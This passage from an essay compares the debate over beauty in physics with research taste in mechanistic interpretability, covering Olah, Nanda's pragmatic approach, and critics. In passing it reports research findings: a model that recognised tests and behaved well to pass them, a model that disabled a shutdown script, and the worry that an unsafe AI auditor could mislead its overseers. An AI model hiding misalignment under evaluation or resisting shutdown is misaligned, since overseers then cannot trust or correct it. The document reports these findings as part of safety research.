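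Finally, Hossenfelder blames the way physicists organise their work. She argues that short contracts and the wish to agree with colleagues keep people in popular programmes, while other problems, such as what happens in a quantum measurement, get too little attention. In December 2015, LHC data showed a small excess of photon pairs. Physicists posted ten papers about it within a day of the announcement and about 500 within eight months, but the excess turned out to be a statistical fluctuation. Butterfield thinks it was reasonable to look closely at a possible anomaly when data were so scarce, but the amount of effort worries him, and he agrees that the field should support more varied research.

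Butterfield doubts that physics has taken a wrong turn, because a field can also stall for lack of data. He adds that supersymmetry may be a valuable tool for understanding quantum field theory even if it does not describe nature. Glashow, who co-proposed the charm quark, reviewed the book in *Inference* under the title "Long Lost Love". *Inference* summarises his reply as saying that beauty may be at issue if physics has been derailed, but is not at fault. Appell (2018), in *The trouble with beauty*, denied that physics was lost and pointed to the discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. But those discoveries confirmed theories that were decades old, so they do little to defend the more recent choices that Hossenfelder criticises.

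Hossenfelder's evidence is stronger against naturalness than against beauty in general. A physicist could find supersymmetry beautiful for its mathematics without expecting its particles to be light. Hossenfelder has not given up on beauty altogether. Scientific American's *How Physics Lost Its Way* quotes her closing prediction that the next breakthrough in physics "will be beautiful."

### Where the sense of beauty comes from

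Physicists have some reasons to expect beautiful theories to be more likely to be true. A simple theory has fewer adjustable parts, so it is less likely to fit the data by accident. Symmetry can also reduce the number of quantities a physicist has to work out. These reasons support valuing simplicity and symmetry, but they do not show that everything physicists admire is a sign of truth.

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister proposed that scientists come to find beautiful the kinds of theory that have succeeded before. He called this "aesthetic induction". If theories with a certain symmetry keep making good predictions, scientists grow fond of that symmetry and look for it in new theories. Their taste should then help while new problems resemble old ones and mislead when they do not, as when astronomers who admired circular orbits had to accept Kepler's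 ellipses. Revolutions in science would eventually change what scientists find beautiful.

A claim can also feel right without such a record behind it. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, showed people additions made of dot patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether the sums were correct. People accepted more of the sums when the patterns were symmetrical. This included more of the wrong sums, which they should have been better at rejecting if symmetry had merely made the dots easier to count. One explanation is that the mind processes symmetrical patterns easily and people mistake this ease for correctness. The experiment shows that symmetry can make a false statement seem true, though it tested snap judgements, and a physicist has years to check an equation.

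### What working scientists say about beauty

Most scientists are more cautious than Dirac. In 2021 Brandon Vaidyanathan's team surveyed 3,442 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the UK and the US. The response rate was only 15.2%, though the team described the study as being about work and well-being so that it would not attract mainly people who cared about beauty. *Beauty is truth* (Spencer 2022) reported that 34% disagreed that mathematical beauty is a good indicator of scientific truth and 27% agreed. Among physicists, 70% rejected Dirac's maxim and 9% accepted it. *Aha = wow* (Ritz and Vaidyanathan) later gave 77% and 8% for the same question. These results support Butterfield's claim that physicists are not naive about beauty, although people may rely on it more than they admit in a survey.

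Beauty seems to matter more as a motive. According to Spencer, 62% of the scientists said that beauty had motivated them to pursue a scientific career, and 50% said that it helped them persevere through difficulty or failure. In a related analysis, *Aesthetic experiences and flourishing in science*, Jacobi, Varga and Vaidyanathan (2022) found that scientists who more often experienced beauty, awe and wonder at work also reported greater well-being. The correlation was modest, at 0.19, and happier people may notice beauty more. Neither result shows that scientists who follow beauty make more discoveries.

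The survey also found that about 75% of the scientists saw beauty in the things they study, such as cells and stars, while 61% saw it in theories. Arguments about physics tend to conflate these two kinds of beauty. The difference matters because a theory may be false even if scientists find it beautiful, whereas the cells they see under a microscope exist regardless. Biologists were more likely to associate beauty with complexity, and physicists with symmetry and simplicity.

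### How far the comparison applies to Olah

Olah's research is mostly closer to cell biology than to theoretical physics. Physicists used beauty to choose between theories when data were scarce, whereas Olah uses it to choose what to examine in neural networks, which researchers can probe easily. A physicist who admired supersymmetry in the 1980s had to wait decades for a collider that could test it, but someone who admires a circuit can remove a neuron and see what happens the same day. Hossenfelder's complaint that beauty has replaced evidence therefore mostly does not apply to him.

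The concern about beauty in physics does apply to interpretability when researchers start to admire their explanations. Reber and colleagues' result suggests that they may accept a tidy reading of a circuit partly because it is easy to take in. The representation-theory account of how networks learn group operations was beautiful but turned out to be incomplete. It was easier to test than theories in particle physics because other researchers could use the same kind of network, and they did so within about a year.

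Another criticism is stronger when applied to interpretability. Theos' *Beauty truth and the sciences* (2023) says that beauty in objects can attract scientists "into paying attention to one part of nature over another". Butterfield uses an analogy from the astronomer Arthur Eddington to explain a similar bias: people who fish with a ten-centimetre mesh should not conclude that the lake contains only fish longer than that. Researchers who pick the most attractive circuits may likewise describe each one correctly and still get a wrong idea of the whole network. Quick experiments on the chosen circuits would not correct this, but studying a random sample of neurons would help.

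If past successes shape scientists' taste, as McAllister argues, researchers in a young field have few successes to draw on and have to borrow their taste from mathematics, physics or biology. Olah's biological idea of beauty is less likely than a physicist's to make someone dismiss a messy mechanism, but it also gives less guidance. Someone who can find beauty in both symmetry and rich disorder has little reason to look in one place rather than another.

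Hossenfelder's worry about crowding still applies too, because researchers can all spend their time on the same idea even when experiments are easy to run. They may also never go back and check an old result. If Cammarata is right that he and Olah misread the original evidence for superposition, the mistake lasted more than six years, even though researchers could have repeated the key measurements at any time.

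## Should researchers follow their taste or work back from safety goals?

Most of the researchers who have argued over this want some of both approaches. They disagree about the proportions and about how soon a researcher following their curiosity should have to show that a finding is useful.

### The argument for taste

Olah gave his reasons in a short side note, but his other writing fills them in. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

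1. Researchers in a young field do not yet know which hypotheses to consider.
2. To work back from a goal, they need a fairly good map of what lies between them and it.
3. Researchers who follow their own varied tastes will make the observations from which someone can draw that map.
4. So, for the time being, following taste will do more for safety than working back from safety goals.

Olah has a good example of how looking for something in particular can mislead. Suppose a researcher wants to know where an image network represents dogs' heads. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from the activations of one layer. The probe may find a "dog head detector" in a layer too early to have one. That layer has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, but these together predict a dog's head very well.

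Yet Olah also works back from a safety goal in the same note. He would like to show that a model will never lie in any situation, not just on average. He thinks this might be possible if researchers had a complete set of the model's features to check, which would require solving superposition. If Cammarata is right about neurons, Olah overestimated one of the main obstacles. That supports his warning about planning without a map, though his taste did not lead him to notice the mistake either.

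The claim that varied tastes will produce the map has the least evidence behind it. Kuhn thought fact-gathering in a field without a paradigm was close to random, as *mech interp lacks good paradigms* points out, and Olah does not show that following taste works better. His argument also assumes that researchers' tastes differ. If they all admire the same sort of circuit, they will map only a small area in detail.

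### Whether the field still lacks a paradigm

Olah's argument applies only until interpretability has a paradigm. In August 2026, Batson gave a talk titled "Interpretability: From Art Towards Science". According to his abstract, Anthropic's team had found many biological or even psychological phenomena in networks and had traced some of them to specific vectors and matrices. He still described the analysis as "artisanal", but he promised concrete open problems that mathematicians could work on. A field that can offer outsiders such problems has progressed since 2020. However, researchers still disagree about whether the neuron is the right unit to study, so they have hardly settled the field's foundations.

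Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from neuroscience. Researchers who look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. Removing an artificial neuron to see what stops working resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Sharkey thinks the field is instead in a crisis, partly because it has no satisfactory definition of a feature and partly because sparse autoencoders have disappointed people. He accepts that interpretability may count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning.

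Some of Olah's argument would still hold under this new label, since Kuhn thought that scientists in a crisis also question basic assumptions and try new ideas. But researchers in a crisis already have plenty of hypotheses and mostly need ways to choose between them, and experiments are better for that than taste.

### The pragmatic case

People have complained before that interpretability is prettier than it is useful. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critic wrote of the images researchers generate to show what a neuron responds to, "it's pretty but is this useful?"

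Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind make the fullest case for working back from goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had been trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, but they now start by picking a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help advanced AI go well. Then they choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star.

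Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This technique, called steering, is simple, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it.

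Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. They made the autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations more accurately, but learned little from this because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned far more by testing a prediction that classifiers based on the extracted features would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. They still think sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody knew to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

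The team calls curiosity "genuinely powerful" but warns that what is intellectually satisfying may be neither true nor important. They suggest that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then show that their insights can do something, even something as modest as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. Researchers may choose this test after they have explored.

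They also admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards "fancy" methods. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

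Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a convert to probes, a "really simple, really boring technique". Olah's dog example shows how a probe can mislead someone who wants to understand a network. But someone who only wants to detect dangerous requests may not care in which layer the network recognises them.

Nanda's team isn't attacking Olah's aesthetics, and calls it "very reasonable" to care about scientific beauty as well as safety. They think the two goals are fairly compatible, since working out why a model is deceptive is a satisfying puzzle. They also grant that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, and that some of the field should pursue it. But they think so many researchers already prefer such work that an additional researcher should probably do something more pragmatic.

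Nanda's team relies mostly on its own experience as evidence, and its main example partly supports following taste. The team says that Lindsey's group picks an interesting question or behaviour and plays around with it until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the result but not very helpful along the way. So curiosity contributed much to this success, though the work started from a safety problem and Nanda's team considers Lindsey's group unusually good at exploring.

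A reader of the post used Kuhn to support the pragmatists. Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute. If so, working on acute problems may be how a field gets a paradigm, and researchers need not wait for one before they start. But they do have to agree on which problems are acute, and a young field lacks that agreement.

### A harsher verdict

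In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argued that an explanation people could hold in mind would have to compress terabytes of weights into about a paragraph, which would leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

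Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding which parts of the large language model Chinchilla handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change how a model behaves.

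They suggest, without naming Olah in that passage, that mechanistic interpretability attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes", as opposed to the "scruffies" who accept systems too complex to explain neatly. This fits Olah only partly, since he admires networks for a richness like that of biology. We can learn little about whether a research programme will work from why people like it, so the argument has to rest on the track record.

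Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, lists several practical gains, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better designs for some language models. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, though steering is closer to the approach they recommend than to tracing circuits.

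Olah hopes that the features of even a huge network fall into families, such as neurons that each represent a certain word in a certain language. People could then understand the network as they understand a huge database, by knowing how it is organised. Rare cases are a harder problem than size. Nanda's team suspects that networks have some legible structure and also a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". If so, researchers with an eye for beauty will be good at finding the legible structure but may be tempted to stop there.

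### The ambitious reply

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the attempt to understand networks fully for its usefulness rather than its elegance. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, or they can use a debugger, which may show them at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way when researchers cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether it is scheming. People who know why a safeguard works also have a better idea of when it will fail, which matters if future AI systems are very different from today's.

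Gao thinks open-ended exploration is especially good at producing breakthroughs, but he also wants measurements. In one test, researchers write explanations of a network's features, replace its real activations with those the explanations predict, and check whether the network still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so they have to use weaker tests.

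He also points to progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team trains models with very few connections and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team designed these new models to be readable, and neurons chosen at random from them are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

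One reader replied that no human could hold in mind all the detail an AI model has learned from the world, and that a more modest goal would be hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one. By contrast, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that when researchers pursue both understanding and a performance score, they end up working mainly for the score. Neither Gao nor Nanda would let researchers rely on taste alone for long, and they disagree mainly about which tests are worth passing.

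### Training and checking taste

Olah treats research taste as a skill that can be learned. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), he defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He explained that it is hard to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so researchers find out only a few times a year whether they chose well. His exercises provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. In one, a researcher lists some ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings that still seem wrong. In another, when someone else tries an idea the researcher has also had, the researcher compares the result with what they expected.

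A mentor can pass on mistakes as well as good judgement, so Olah also asks researchers where their community's taste has been wrong in the past few years, and tells them to make the best case for a neighbouring school of thought. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, said that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody had dismissed. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice.

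In 2021 Olah also wanted goals to influence taste. He advised people not to force themselves to work on something they find dull, because they will do it less well. But he hoped the problems they thought most important would come to excite them most, and he told them to check whether their interests matched their goals.

Nanda also regards taste as mostly learned, but he wants researchers to check their progress more often. Olah suggested that they step back every year or two and ask what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, though Olah was talking about larger commitments. The team says exploration takes more taste than work on a set task does, and it advises people whose explorations keep leading nowhere to build their skills on set tasks first.

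### Measurements of research judgement

Two recent studies examine research judgement, though neither isolates aesthetic taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts on language models which of two competing ideas had performed better in published tests. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. An AI system trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right for 29 (64.4%).

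The experts often picked the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. This is the closest either study comes to measuring the effect of beauty, but mathematical complexity is a poor proxy for beauty, since complicated mathematics can be ugly. Wen and colleagues also left out papers whose main aim was understanding, so their result may not apply to work like Olah's. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that smaller models with similar training could match or beat leading general-purpose ones, but did not show how much this would help researchers choose ideas.

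For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 AI safety research proposals written by an AI model, with four people scoring each. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgements they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in the scores, and estimated agreement on these at 77%.

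So the 77% describes clear cases, and it measures agreement, not whether the preferred proposals would have worked. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Some early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal (17%). Others came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work (23%), or from giving different weights to importance, novelty and tractability (21%). This somewhat supports Olah's argument, which depends on people's tastes differing, but it is a problem for his exercise with mentors, because two good mentors may well give opposite ratings.

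### Leaving the understanding to AI

Olah's taste and his safety goals may conflict over automated interpretability, which uses AI systems to analyse and explain other AI systems. In a typical version, a model reads passages that make a neuron fire and describes what they have in common. Researchers then test whether the description predicts when the neuron will fire on new text.

AI systems already do much of this work. In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Olah said that his team used Claude to label features, and that its labels were often true but too general. In Goodfire's November 2026 study, an AI judge tested the descriptions of neurons. A large model uses so many neurons for each token that humans would struggle to do all this work themselves.

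Olah was nonetheless suspicious of automation, and said that "maybe in some ways this is my aesthetic coming in". He wants humans to understand neural networks, and he compared himself to mathematicians who feel that a computer's proof does not count. In 2023 he had given the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Its proof relies on a computer to check more cases than a person could.

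He also argued that an unsafe AI system might mislead people who used it to check whether other systems were safe. Compilers pose a similar risk. Programmers trust them to turn code into something a computer can run, but a compiler that contained malware could insert it into the next compiler. Olah did not think this was a big concern for AI in 2024, but he wondered about more powerful systems. In his 2023 note, he wrote that many ways around the problem would probably make interpretability more likely to fail at the same time as other safety methods. He conceded in the interview, "maybe I'm just rationalizing".

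A recent proof helps separate the aesthetic objection from the one about trust. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can accept the proof without trusting Claude, but those who want to understand it may still be unhappy with its length.

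Interpretability rarely has a checker like this. Wu and colleagues could prove things about small networks that perform group operations, but no program can certify that a description of a neuron in a large model leaves nothing out. So Olah's argument about trust is good, whatever his motives. It supports independent checks on AI auditors, but it does not show that humans have to do all the analysis.

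AI systems judge research poorly, which is another reason to keep humans involved for now. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Olah wrote in 2023 that he and his colleagues would gladly embrace automation if it proved to be the best path. He also liked a middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and humans verify the important parts. Someone would still need taste to decide which parts are important.
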